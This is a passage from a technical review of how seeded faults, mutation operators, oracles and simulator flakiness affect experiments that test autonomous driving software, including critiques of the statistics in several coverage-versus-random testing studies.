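Here d_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. A fault is critical if the margin is positive without it and zero or negative with it. In one example, another car cuts in on a motorway and the margin falls from 20 metres to 2. If a fault then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, the car can no longer stop in time.

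Finding such faults took four steps:

1. Run a drive without faults and record the system's variables at every frame.
2. For each frame, insert one of 41 kinds of wrong value into a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the variables affect each other.
3. Use the model to predict the car's motion at the next step, and recalculate the safety margin.
4. Simulate only the faults that the model predicts to be critical.

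The faults corrupted the outputs of software modules, for example by making an obstacle vanish or setting the throttle to full, rather than individual bits. On three simulated drives with Apollo, the method selected 561 faults in less than four hours. Simulating them took about another 54 hours, and 460 (82%) caused a hazard. Trying every candidate fault on just one of the drives would have taken 615 days.

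All 460 hazardous faults occurred in only 68 of the 7,200 frames. One of the three drives had no critical faults because the other vehicles stayed in a different lane. This supports the idea behind situation coverage, that whether a fault has a visible effect depends on the surroundings. But Jha and colleagues chose faults to suit the drives, whereas a tester has to choose drives without knowing the faults. Their faults also lasted for one frame, while a design defect is always present and so has many more chances to cause a hazard.

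A fault's effect also depends on which module it hits. When Yuan and Kurdahi's test bench flipped bits in different parts of a modular system, faults in control reduced mission success most and faults in perception least. Control sends its output directly to the vehicle, so no later module can correct an error.

### Training data, training programs and weights

Most of a neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Ma and colleagues proposed 16 mutation operators for such networks. Five change the training data, for example by giving some images the wrong label. Three change the training program, for example by removing a layer of the network. The other eight alter a trained network. One of these, Gaussian fuzzing, changes the network's weights, as *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) explains.

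Changing the training data or program means retraining the network for every mutant, so *DeepMetis* (2021) notes that altering a trained network tends to take less computation. But developers can easily mislabel images or forget a layer, and it is harder to think of a mistake that would add random noise to finished weights. Ma and colleagues say they designed their operators to measure the quality of test data, not to simulate human faults directly.

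Ma and colleagues also had to change the mutation score. A large set of test images nearly always contains one that a mutant gets wrong, so almost every mutant would count as killed. Instead, they counted each combination of a mutant and an image class separately. With 20 mutants and ten classes, there are 200 combinations. If the test images expose errors in 120 of them, the score is 0.6. They tried the method on handwritten digits and small photographs, not on driving.

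In *DeepCrime*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) extracted 35 mutation operators from three published collections of real faults in deep learning systems, drawn from sources such as programming forums, bug reports and interviews. Their tool, DeepCrime, implements 24 of them, including deleting training data and changing labels. They excluded faults that crash the program, because such mutants are easy to kill and don't help measure the quality of the tests.

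Many of these operators can be applied mildly or severely, and DeepCrime's score depends on how mild a fault the test data can reveal. Humbatova and colleagues give the example of deleting between 0% and 99% of the training data. If the training data reveals the fault once more than 5% is deleted, but the test data reveals it only from 25%, the test data scores (99 − 25) / (99 − 5) = 0.79. Training is partly random, so the researchers trained each original network and each mutant 20 times and compared the results statistically.

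On five deep learning systems, DeepCrime distinguished weak test data from strong far better than DeepMutation++, a tool that alters trained networks. Unlike the results from AVFI and DriveFI, this is evidence about tests. However, the comparison is between two ways of mutating a network and does not show whether any coverage criterion finds more faults. The tests were sets of inputs to a network rather than drives, and a network can become slightly less accurate without changing what the car does, especially if the planner combines its output with other information. No mutation operator applied to training data will reproduce a defect in the planner itself.

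### Perception output

Experimenters can also bypass the sensors and the network and directly change the perception output that the rest of the car uses. They might delete a pedestrian from the list of detected objects or move a lorry two metres to the left. The same change can represent the effect of many causes, such as a dirty lens, poor training data or an overloaded processor. This method works with any kind of sensor, but it requires a list of detected objects, which an end-to-end system may not have.

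In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) call these false perceptions hallucinations. In their simulation, a car had to cross a junction without traffic lights through a stream of five vehicles that had right of way. They ran it 8,695 times without injected hallucinations and 9,661 times with the injection software switched on. The last column of the table compares the odds of a collision with those in the runs without injection.

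| Hallucination | What the car perceives | Collision odds, relative to ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | A real vehicle disappears | 5.20 |
| Blind region | All vehicles within a 40° to 60° sector disappear | 4.92 |
| Angular drift | Vehicles appear 5° to 25° out of place | 2.52 |
| Phantom | A vehicle appears that does not exist | 2.23 |
| Latency | The information is about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds old | 1.81 |
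| Linear drift | Distances to the junction are wrong by up to 100% | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

For all fault types together, the odds of a collision were 3.09 times as high as in ordinary runs. Collisions were rare in ordinary runs, with odds of roughly 1 in 100, so even the runs with missed detections ended in a collision less than a tenth of the time. If these faults were used as mutants, a test suite with only one or two such drives would usually miss them.

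The layout of the junction, where all the traffic came from the left, made a large difference. Rotating the car's view by 25° to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.23, but no rotation to the left changed them significantly. A test suite containing only this junction would therefore seem good at exposing one calibration fault and poor at exposing the opposite one. Hiding or inventing the third vehicle in the stream reduced the odds to 0.24 times their usual level.

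Nascimento and colleagues also measured how close the car came to other vehicles. The closest distance averaged 8.62 metres in ordinary runs and 1.73 metres less in runs set to have a "permanent" hallucination. In those runs, the software determined once, at the start, whether to inject a hallucination, with a probability of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%. If the five settings were equally common, only about 18% of the runs had one. Even if the closest distance had been zero in every run with a hallucination, the average would have fallen by only 1.57 metres. The hallucinations therefore cannot explain the whole drop, and something else must have differed between the two groups.

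The collision figures look more reliable. The odds of a collision did not differ significantly from those in ordinary runs at injection probabilities of 1% and 5%, but were 8.53 times as high at 50%. A better comparison would also have included runs with the injection software on and the probability set to zero.

The experiment tested the car and did not compare test suites or adequacy criteria. Its simple controller looked for gaps in traffic, and its perceived objects came from the simulator's records with some sensor error added. A real perception system makes mistakes that depend on the scene, such as losing a pedestrian against a dark background. Deleting a chosen vehicle with a fixed probability does not reproduce that dependence or identify which component developers should repair, although a hazard analysis can help them decide which false perceptions to test.

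### Using language models to prepare fault tests

All these methods require someone to decide what to break, where and when. Abboush and colleagues used language models for part of this work. They gave the models 134 written safety requirements, such as keeping a safe distance if the car's speed data becomes uncertain. The models had to classify each requirement as concerning either a sensor or an actuator, such as the brakes. For the sensor requirements, they also had to name the sensor or sensors to disturb.

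The best model, GPT-4o, achieved F1 scores of 88% on the first task and 97.5% on the second. F1 penalises both wrong answers and missed ones. The second task covered only part of generating fault tests, because the model chose from a list of five sensors and an engineer still decided when the fault should occur.

Abboush and colleagues then ran some of the tests on simulated models of a petrol engine and a vehicle's dynamics, without an autonomous driving system. In one run, the simulated system tolerated a delayed accelerator signal for the first 120 seconds, but engine speed later deviated unacceptably, so a test of only 120 seconds would have missed the problem.

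Yuan and Kurdahi's FaultGene produces complete tests for driving systems. It gives a language model a program that describes a simulated drive, together with the type, timing and severity of a fault, and the model rewrites the program to include the fault's effects. The researchers trained the model on 600 combinations of drives and faults and evaluated it on 200 others. For the modular driving system, 89% of the generated programs compiled and ran to the end, compared with 55% for a language model without this training.

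Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that FaultGene cuts preparation from 12 hours to 10 minutes per fault type. The saving for a whole test campaign is proportionally smaller, because the drives take just as long to run. For 20 fault types and 1,000 drives, they estimate that the total falls from 440 hours to 203. Neither estimate includes the work of building FaultGene, which required manually prepared reference drives.

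Neither project compares adequacy criteria. FaultGene's tests would also be a poor choice for doing so, because the researchers revised its training examples until the fault had a visible effect on the drive. Such tests help show how a car behaves when something breaks, but to judge a coverage criterion fairly, the tests must be written or generated without knowledge of which faults they are supposed to find.

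## When a seeded fault counts as detected

A seeded fault can be present in every drive of a test suite and still go unnoticed. A tester learns of it only if the faulty code or network runs, the system's internal state becomes wrong, the car drives differently, and an oracle reports the difference. An experiment's result depends on which of these events counts as detection.

### From execution to detection

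As an example, an invented planner brakes if the car would reach the vehicle ahead in less than three seconds. It calculates this time by dividing the gap by the closing speed, which is the car's speed minus the speed of the vehicle ahead. A mutation operator changes the minus to a plus. In the four tests below, the car drives at 15 m/s. The vehicle ahead either stands still or drives at 10 m/s and turns off the road after four seconds.

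| Test | Closing speed (original, mutant) | Effect of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicle 100 m ahead | 15 and 15 m/s | None, because adding zero and subtracting zero give the same result |
| Moving vehicle 100 m ahead | 5 and 25 m/s | The value is wrong, but the gap is too large for either version to brake |
| Moving vehicle 50 m ahead | 5 and 25 m/s | The mutant brakes needlessly but hits nothing |
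| Moving vehicle 50 m ahead, another close behind | 5 and 25 m/s | The mutant brakes needlessly and the vehicle behind runs into it |

All four tests execute the faulty line, so statement coverage does not distinguish them. Three produce a wrong value, two change how the car drives, and one ends in a collision. The share of tests that detect the fault is therefore 100%, 75%, 50% or 25%, depending on which of these outcomes counts as detection. The definition can also determine whether a coverage criterion looks useful. For example, a criterion might prompt testers to add traffic behind the car. The traffic does not help detect the fault if a wrong value is enough for a kill, which mutation researchers call weak killing, but it determines whether the fault is detected if only collisions count.

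*Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) describes a real fault of this kind in Autoware. The perception module measures the distance to an obstacle from the centre of the car, and the planner also ignores the car's size. The distance is wrong whenever there is an obstacle, but this may not matter on a straight road. When the researchers placed an obstacle at different distances from a turning car's starting point, the car hit it only between 14.6 and 15.26 metres, a 66-centimetre range.

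### Safety rules, driving quality and comparison

The simplest oracles apply fixed rules. DriveFuzz, a tool by Kim and colleagues, generates simulated drives and reports collisions, speeding, lane departures and red-light violations. It also reports when a car stands still for more than 60 seconds without a legitimate reason.

To check these five oracles, the researchers injected one error for each and ran it in 100 different drives. For example, they disabled traffic-light detection or forced the steering to the left. The oracles detected the intended misbehaviour in 496 of the 500 drives. All four misses were lane departures, which the researchers attributed to a known problem with the simulator's lane sensor.

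The errors were blatant, however, so the check provides little evidence about subtle faults. Every drive was also meant to go wrong, so the check doesn't measure how often the oracles raise false alarms during good driving. In the drive used to check the collision oracle, another vehicle hit the car from behind. The oracle correctly registered a collision, but it does not determine who was to blame.

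Fixed rules also miss a car that weaves within its lane. Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella (2021) looked for finer measures in *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*. They extracted 126 metrics, such as the variation in speed or steering angle, from 281 papers on human driving. Their simulator had no other traffic, which ruled out metrics such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, and they kept 26.

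They then had 63 people with driving licences rate short video clips of a simulated car on a five-point scale. The clips showed either a neural network that drove well or mutants of it that drove visibly badly. Of the 26 metrics, 25 correlated with the ratings on at least one of three tracks, but only 13 did so when the researchers combined the tracks. The strongest correlation overall was −0.64, for the car's average distance from the centre of the lane. Agreement among the raters was only "fair" on a standard scale.

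Jahangirova and colleagues built oracles that accept a section of road only if every metric m stays within its threshold t:

m₁ ≤ t₁ and m₂ ≤ t₂ and … and mₙ ≤ tₙ

The researchers made 50 mutants of each of two driving networks, DAVE-2 and Chauffeur. They set aside the 39 that crashed or crossed a line, since simple rules already detect those. They then used a solver to search for the thresholds that would catch the most of DAVE-2's remaining 28 mutants while keeping false alarms on the original network below a set limit. Finally, they tested those thresholds on Chauffeur and its remaining 33 mutants. The table shows some of the results.

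| Metrics in the oracle | Chauffeur mutants killed | Road sections with false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 33 | None |
| 2, looser thresholds | 16 of 33 | None |
| 5 | 21 of 33 | None |
| 7 | 24 of 33 | None |
| 2, tighter thresholds | 33 of 33 | 7% |

The perfect score in the last row is misleading. A mutant counted as killed if it set off an alarm on at least one section of road. The unmodified Chauffeur set off alarms on two sections, so it would also have counted as killed under this rule.

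The 24 kills without false alarms are better evidence, but that count is probably somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best of 28 reported combinations of oracle size and false-alarm limit, which could be identified only from the test results. Some oracles that had raised no false alarms on DAVE-2 raised them on 25% to 39% of the sections that Chauffeur drove.

The choice of oracle had a large effect. Rules against crashing and crossing lines would have detected 17 of Chauffeur's 50 mutants (34%). Adding the seven-metric oracle raises the total to 41 (82%) without any extra drives.

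Testers can also compare the mutant with the original instead of using a standard of good driving. They record the path of each version and count the mutant as killed if the paths differ by more than a set tolerance. In the invented example, this would catch the needless braking even with nobody behind. But it also catches harmless changes and improvements. And if the tolerance is smaller than the simulator's variation between runs, an exact copy of the original can count as a killed mutant.

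### Background failures

A failure unrelated to the seeded fault can easily be mistaken for a detection of that fault. Three of the 34 bugs that DriveFuzz found were in the simulator, CARLA. In one case, CARLA did not apply the steering commands properly, and the car left its planned path and crashed into a building. If an experimenter had seeded a fault in the planner, this crash would have looked like a detection of that fault.

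The problem gets worse as a suite grows. If 30% of drives fail even without a seeded fault, ten independent drives have a 97% chance of producing at least one failure. An experimenter who counts any failure as a detection would conclude that the suite exposes nearly every seeded change, even an edit to a code comment that has no effect on driving.

Running the same number of drives without the fault gives a baseline, but a difference from that baseline may be due to chance. In another invented example, 30 of 100 drives fail without the fault and 37 of 100 fail with it. If each set of drives had its own random traffic, a fault with no effect would produce a difference of at least 7 failures in either direction about 29% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −6 to 20 failures per 100 drives.

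Pairing the drives gives more information. A random seed is a number that determines a simulator's random choices, such as where other vehicles start. The experimenter runs each seed once with the fault and once without it, so that both versions meet the same traffic. The totals of 30 and 37 could then arise in very different ways:

| Result for the same seed | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Fails with and without the fault | 30 | 15 |
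| Fails only with the fault | 7 | 22 |
| Fails only without the fault | 0 | 15 |
| Passes with and without the fault | 63 | 48 |

If the simulator always repeats a drive exactly, the fault must have caused every changed result. In case A, seven drives exposed the fault. In case B, 22 did, but the fault also prevented 15 failures, so subtraction greatly undercounts the drives that exposed it. Faults can prevent failures in practice. In Nascimento and colleagues' junction simulation, hiding or inventing one particular vehicle made collisions less likely.

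If the simulator does not repeat drives exactly, some of the changes may be due to chance. A fault with no effect would produce a split as uneven as case A's seven to none only 1.6% of the time, so case A is fairly good evidence that the fault has an effect. Case B is not, because a fault with no effect would produce a split as uneven as 22 to 15 about 32% of the time.

Comparing paired drives doesn't always show whether the seeded fault caused a failure. When a drive fails both with and without the fault, the fault may or may not have contributed to the failure in the seeded version. The fault might also delay the car slightly, so that it reaches a junction at the moment that triggers an unrelated bug. The fault then changes the result, but fixing the unrelated bug would remove the failure.

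### When the same test passes and fails

Fixing the random seed controls only the randomness that a simulator's developers add on purpose, such as random pedestrian routes. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, distinguish this from unintended nondeterminism, which can come from bugs or from the order in which parallel tasks finish. Software engineers call a test flaky if it can both pass and fail without any change to the test or the software.

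Many driving simulators run on game engines, whose designers care more about smooth graphics than exact repetition. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, ran six tests in CARLA 1,000 times each and measured how much the road users' positions varied. They considered a standard deviation of up to 1 centimetre acceptable. The deviation was negligible when only pedestrians took part, but it reached 3 centimetres with two vehicles that did not collide and 59 centimetres after a vehicle hit a pedestrian.

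Variation stayed below a centimetre in all six tests when the researchers kept processor load at 75% or less and ignored everything after a collision. They suggest ending a test as soon as a collision occurs. Large deviations can also be rare. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three were off by more than about 10 centimetres. At that rate, there is a 74% chance that 100 repeats would include no large deviations.

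Osikowicz and colleagues ran 128 CARLA tests ten times each with an end-to-end driving system, and in 40 of them (31%) the number of violations varied between runs. At one four-way junction, the car sometimes passed safely, sometimes got stuck facing another car and sometimes hit it. In another test, the car drove through a street barrier every time and its behaviour looked the same in each run, but CARLA's collision sensor, which served as the oracle, reported anything from zero to five collisions.

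Osikowicz and colleagues found no variation in 200 tests with a simpler simulator, MetaDrive. This shows that exact repetition is possible, but the MetaDrive tests used a different driving system and had no pedestrians or cyclists, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the simulator.

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found even larger differences between test setups. They ran each test ten times and checked up to four requirements, such as staying in lane and keeping clear of other vehicles. The table gives the share of tests that passed in some runs and failed in others, for the requirement with the most inconsistent results.

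| Driving system and simulator | Flaky tests | Minutes per run |
|---|---|---|
| BeamNG's own driver, lane-keeping only | 1% | 1 |
| Pylot (modular), in CARLA | 6% | 5.6 |
| CARLA's own controller | 16% | 1.5 |
| Transfuser (end-to-end), in CARLA | 40% | 12 |
| BeamNG's own driver, with traffic | 74% | 2 |

Repeating a test gives it more chances to fail. With Pylot, counting the worst of ten runs instead of a single run raised the number of tests that violated the required distance to other vehicles from 19 to 66. An experimenter who reran only the faulty version would attribute such extra failures to the fault. For CARLA's own controller, Amini and colleagues report a rise from 0 to 645 on the same requirement, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that only 66 of 1,000 tests were flaky there.

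Some researchers remove flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded the 1% to 5% of its tests that were found to be flaky. Amini and colleagues argue against removing them. They watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found physically impossible events, such as the street disappearing, in only one. The rest showed either an unstable controller or small differences between plausible drives, which may point to real weaknesses in the driving system.

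Whether a test fails can also depend on how realistic the simulator is. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran 592 tests in both a simple, fast simulator and a detailed, slow one. The two simulators agreed on 78.5% of tests for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, but mostly because the car passed in both. Only 1.7% of tests failed in both simulators, which was fewer than one in ten of the tests that failed in at least one.

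Some of this disagreement may be flakiness, since Sorokin and colleagues ran each test only once per simulator for this comparison. But the disagreement also has systematic causes. For one of the driving systems, the fast simulator supplies the true positions of obstacles instead of laser scans, so a fault seeded in the code that interprets laser scans would have no effect there. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a method that runs tests in two simulators and prioritizes results on which they agree. This reduces false detections but may dismiss faults that only one simulator can reveal.

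### Killing as a statistical test

Since a single drive can mislead, experimenters can run both versions many times and define killing statistically, as Humbatova and colleagues did with retrained networks in DeepCrime. As *MuFF* (2025) explains, a mutant counts as killed only if it meets two conditions:

p-value < α and effect size ≥ β

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the mutation had no effect. The effect size measures how large the difference is. The experimenters choose the thresholds α and β in advance. DeepCrime compares a network's accuracy, but the same rule could apply to a car's failure rate or its smallest distance from another vehicle.

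Both conditions are needed because, with enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. With 10,000 drives of each version, an increase in the failure rate from 30% to 31.5% would be significant at the usual threshold of α = 0.05. Setting a minimum effect size lets experimenters decide whether such a small change should count.

The significance threshold also has to account for the number of tests in the suite. Suppose a suite has 100 independent tests, and a mutant counts as killed if any of them shows a significant difference. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, a harmless mutant has about a 99% chance of being counted as killed. Experimenters can avoid this by using a stricter threshold for each test or by making one comparison for the whole suite.

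This takes a lot of computing. An experimenter would need about 710 unpaired drives of each version to have an 80% chance of confirming, at the 5% level, an increase in the failure rate from 30% to 37%. At Pylot's 5.6 minutes per drive, that is more than 130 hours for one fault. Amini and colleagues' 10,000 runs of Pylot add up to about 39 days of simulation, and they dropped Transfuser from their later experiments because it was too slow.

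Some ways to begin take less time. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 tests ten times each before the main experiment to see how flaky the setup is, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes per run. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from one run whether a test is flaky, so that testers can repeat only the doubtful cases. The classifiers had F1 scores of 82% to 96% in three setups.

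Repeating drives also leaves fewer for new situations. A tester limited to 1,000 drives can try 1,000 situations once each or 100 situations ten times each. Trying more situations may reach more faults, but repeating them makes it easier to tell which failures the faults caused.

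## Experiments comparing coverage-guided tests with random tests

Researchers at the University of York have run three experiments on whether situation coverage helps testers find seeded faults in a simulated car. Hawkins and Alexander reported the first in 2019, Tahir and Alexander the second in 2021, and Proma and Alexander the third in 2023, in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*. Each experiment compared a generator that used coverage to choose tests with one that chose them at random. The coverage-guided generator did slightly better in the first experiment and slightly worse in the other two.

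### A simple car on random maps

The car in the 2019 experiment drives around a small network of straight roads, T-junctions and dead ends, looking for a target among parked and moving cars. The simulator logs an accident if the car hits another car, leaves the road or crosses the centre line without good reason. Hawkins and Alexander wrote 20 faults but used only the seven that were easiest to trigger, because the car had so many accidents even without these faults that they would have masked subtler ones.

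The 216-cell situation space has three axes, which are the distances from the car's start to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the target to the previous junction. The guided generator made 20,000 random maps and ran only those that fell into an empty cell, fewer than one in a hundred. The random generator had the same computing time and ran every map it made. Both generators ran each map they used seven times, once per fault. The researchers repeated the comparison five times, and the table gives averages.

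| | Coverage-guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Maps run | about 170 | 218 |
| Cells filled, of 216 | about 170 | about 78 |
| Seeded faults found by the whole suite | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Faults found per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that found all seven faults | about 27% | about 20% |

The guided suite covered more than twice as many cells as the random suite but could not find more faults, because the random suite had already found all seven. At the rates in the last row, a suite of only ten maps would have a 96% chance (guided) or an 89% chance (random) of including at least one map that exposes all seven, and both suites were many times longer than that. This is a ceiling effect, where a test is so easy that good and mediocre methods get the same top score. Hawkins and Alexander had expected that no single map would reveal every fault in a realistic test. They point out that if one can,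 testers would do better to look for that map than to seek variety.

Background failures made the ceiling even easier to reach. About a third of the runs with no seeded fault included an accident. The study counted a fault as found if its code ran and an accident occurred in the same run, whatever the cause. Seven seeded changes that ran every time but had no effect would therefore have produced an average of 2.3 finds per map, about half the number either method recorded. The simulator can repeat a run exactly, so running each map once without a fault would have shown which accidents happened without one.

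The difference of 0.55 faults per map is probably not due to chance. The five repetitions include roughly 850 guided and 1,090 random maps in total, and if the maps are independent, the gap between 27% and 20% is about 3.6 standard errors. But the results for individual faults suggest that the gap may have little to do with coverage.

| Seeded fault | Guided minus random, in percentage points |
|---|---|
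| Waypoint slightly too far north-east | 5 |
| Waypoint slightly too far south-east | 4 |
| First half of the scan for road markings missing | 5 |
| Half the visual resolution for road markings | 3 |
| Half the scanning range for road markings | 6 |
| Car stops turning towards its waypoint while overtaking | 16 |
| Car checks for obstacles only straight ahead while overtaking | 16 |

The two overtaking faults account for 32 of the 55 points in the table. Hawkins and Alexander explain that a car is more likely to overtake when its target is far away, and the guided maps had longer routes because one of the axes was the distance to the target. A random generator tends to produce short routes and isn't required to fill the long-distance cells. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of coverage from that of exposure, the amount of driving in which something can go wrong. A random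 generator restricted to long routes might have done just as well, but the experiment did not include one.

Long routes also take longer to simulate. Multiplying the number of maps by the faults found per map, a calculation that the study does not make, gives about 860 detections for the guided suite and 980 for the random one. These totals don't show that random testing was better overall, because finding the same fault again is worth little. About 46 guided maps and 44 random ones exposed all seven faults. The guided maps were therefore better individually but not per hour of computing. The overtaking faults may be an exception. The guided suite found each of them more often in total if fewer than 57% of random maps exposed it, but the study reports only the differences between the suites.

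### A camera-guided car at a T-junction

Tahir and Alexander used CARLA, a much more realistic simulator. Their car approaches a T-junction at the same time as another vehicle whose path crosses its own. The other vehicle has no perception system. The car uses a neural network to detect that vehicle in front-camera images, and it brakes hard if the detection confidence is high enough, the vehicle is close enough to the centre of the image, and the vehicle fills enough of the image to count as near. Each of the three seeded faults makes one of these conditions too strict, so the car brakes late or not at all.

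The guided generator treats the 12 junction encounters and each of the eight weather and road-surface axes separately. It counts how often it has used each bin, converts the counts into probabilities with a softmax function, and inverts the result. If inverting means taking reciprocals, the weight of a bin used n times is proportional to e⁻ⁿ, so a bin used one more time than another is 37% as likely to be chosen next.

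Tahir and Alexander ran 100 drives per condition, in five sets of 20 with different starting seeds. They repeated the fault-free drives with each fault, using the same seeds. A collision counted as a failure, even if the other vehicle turned into the car too suddenly for it to avoid the crash. The last column gives the difference between the methods and its 95% confidence interval, both calculated from the published counts.

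| Condition | Failures, random | Failures, guided | Guided minus random |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 30 | 30 | 0 (−13 to 13) |
| Fault 1: needs 95% confidence in a detection | 69 | 58 | −11 (−24 to 2) |
| Fault 2: ignores vehicles away from the centre | 54 | 51 | −3 (−17 to 11) |
| Fault 3: brakes only when very close | 40 | 37 | −3 (−16 to 10) |

Random generation produced more failures than coverage guidance with every fault, but all the intervals for the difference include zero. The largest gap, 69 failures against 58, is only 1.6 standard errors, and two equally good methods would differ by at least that much about 11% of the time. Random generation's lead on all three faults adds little evidence, because the researchers used the same situations for each fault. Judging by the intervals, coverage guidance seems unlikely to have an advantage of much more than ten percentage points for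 any of the three faults.

Tahir and Alexander subtracted the 30 background failures and reported that random generation had triggered faults 1, 2 and 3 39, 24 and 10 times, and guided generation 28, 21 and 7 times. Subtraction can miscount triggered faults, so it is safer to count a fault as detected only if it raised the number of failures by more than chance would explain. If the drives are treated as unpaired, both suites detected faults 1 and 2 but not fault 3, which had 40 failures under random generation and 37 under guided generation, against 30 in the background. The drives share seeds, so comparing them one by one might show that fault 3 also had an effect, but the study does not report which drives had different results.

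The two suites also differed very little in coverage. With either generator, 100 drives can cover at most one in 200,000 of the roughly 20 million combinations of bins. There are only 12 + 8 × 6 = 60 single bins, and an unguided generator that picks bins with equal probability on each axis has a 99.8% chance of using all of them in 100 drives. It would also cover about 87% of the 1,584 pairs of bins. The guided generator should cover roughly as many pairs, because it balances each axis without looking at the others. Guidance could therefore only make the bins come up more evenly, and there is no strong reason to expect that to expose more faults.

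### Whether even sampling gives better failure rates

Tahir and Alexander accept that the methods found about the same number of faults, but argue that coverage guidance gives more reliable failure rates for each kind of situation. In their random drives, some junction encounters had a failure rate of 100%, which they put down to uneven sampling. Developers who know which encounters are really dangerous can work on those first.

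The argument is correct in principle, but 100 drives are too few for it to matter much. Spreading them evenly over 12 encounters gives about eight drives each. If the true failure rate is 30%, the standard error of an estimate from eight drives is about 16 percentage points. An encounter with two failures in eight drives has an observed failure rate of 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 65%. Most of the encounters could not be ranked with any confidence.

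With random sampling, the least-tested of the 12 encounters would typically get about four drives, giving it a standard error of about 23 points. Sampling the encounters evenly reduces the worst error to 16 points. Tahir and Alexander give a more extreme example, in which one encounter comes up once and the other 11 share the remaining 99 drives. The chance that at least one encounter gets one drive or none is only about 2%. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes 84 drives per encounter, or about 1,000 in total, which would take 25 hours to simulate at the speed of Tahir and Alexander's computer.

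The weather axes have fewer bins, so each bin gets about 17 drives and the standard error is around 11 points. Tahir and Alexander infer that low road friction has little effect on the car's success because failure rates were similar across the friction bins, but errors of that size could have hidden a considerable effect. Their finding that failures increased with the amount of water on the road is more convincing. It held without a fault and with each of the three faults, and water plausibly causes failures by making the camera images noisier. However, those four results came from the same set of situations, so they aren't separate confirmations.

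A precise failure rate for each situation would still not say how often the car fails in use. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the probability of failure per scenario as

θ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here x is a fully specified test, I(x) is 1 if the car fails it and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) describes how often such conditions arise in operation. An even sample gives thick fog the same weight as clear air. This helps developers find weaknesses, but they must weight the results by real frequencies before estimating risk.

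### Milder faults in the same car

Proma and Alexander suspected that the 2021 faults had been too coarse. They reproduced the junction, car and generators, and seeded milder versions of the three faults.

| Fault | Parameter | Normal | 2021 fault | 2023 fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confidence needed to accept a detection | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Part of the image in which a vehicle counts as a hazard | 0.02–0.98 | 0.3–0.6 | 0.2–0.8 |
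| 3 | Distance threshold for braking | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Under the original fault 1, the car ignores any vehicle that the network detects with a confidence between 0.70 and 0.95. Under the milder version, it ignores only those between 0.70 and 0.80, so fewer situations should lead to a crash. Proma and Alexander predicted that coverage guidance would now beat random generation, because the faults would be harder to find by chance.

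The prediction failed. They report that random generation also revealed the milder faults better, although the two methods were about equal on fault 2. With guided generation, the car failed 27 times with fault 3, less often than with no fault, so the subtraction rule gives a negative count for how often the fault was triggered.

Proma and Alexander suggest that the car's simple algorithm and single camera may explain this result, but chance alone could explain it. If, as in 2021, there were 100 drives and the fault-free count was about 30, a fault with no effect would change the count by three or more about two-thirds of the time.

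Proma and Alexander's fault-free drives show how large such swings can be. They ran three sets of drives with each method. The failure counts were about equal in the first and third sets, but in the second, random generation produced far more failures than guided generation, even though nothing in the car had changed. They attribute the jump to the uneven mix of situations that random generation produces. Whatever the cause, a lead in one set of drives with a seeded fault is weak evidence that one method is better at finding that fault.

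Milder faults made this problem worse because they shrink the effect to be detected while background failures stay just as common. With 100 drives per method, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 20 percentage points between the methods. Detecting a ten-point gap, such as 40% against 50%, with the same probability would take about 390 drives per method. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate advantage for coverage guidance, although the observed difference favored random testing.

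### A mine drone and a positive result

Later York studies moved from cars to a drone that surveys a simulated mine. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) criticises the earlier car studies for choosing seeded faults unsystematically. It derives its own faults from HAZOP, a hazard analysis method that applies guidewords to each function of a system. The guideword "late" led to a drone that detects people three seconds too late, "unintended" to one that registers a false collision every 20 seconds, and "more" to one with too large a threshold for reaching its goal.

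All three faults led to a violation of a safety requirement. The study defined 32 situations from five yes/no axes, picked situations at random and recorded which ones it had covered, so it did not compare two ways of choosing tests. The drone also hit a bar in total darkness without a seeded fault, and half of the 32 situations are dark.

Proma compared coverage-guided tests with random tests in October 2026, and the result was strongly positive. The study seeded five mutants in the drone's flight controller and ran ten drives per mutant with each method.

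| Mutant | Killed, random | Killed, risk-guided |
|---|---|---|
| Changed arithmetic | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Changed boundary condition | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Changed state or assignment | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Changed decision logic | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Changed arithmetic and state | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| All | 12 of 50 (24%) | 48 of 50 (96%) |

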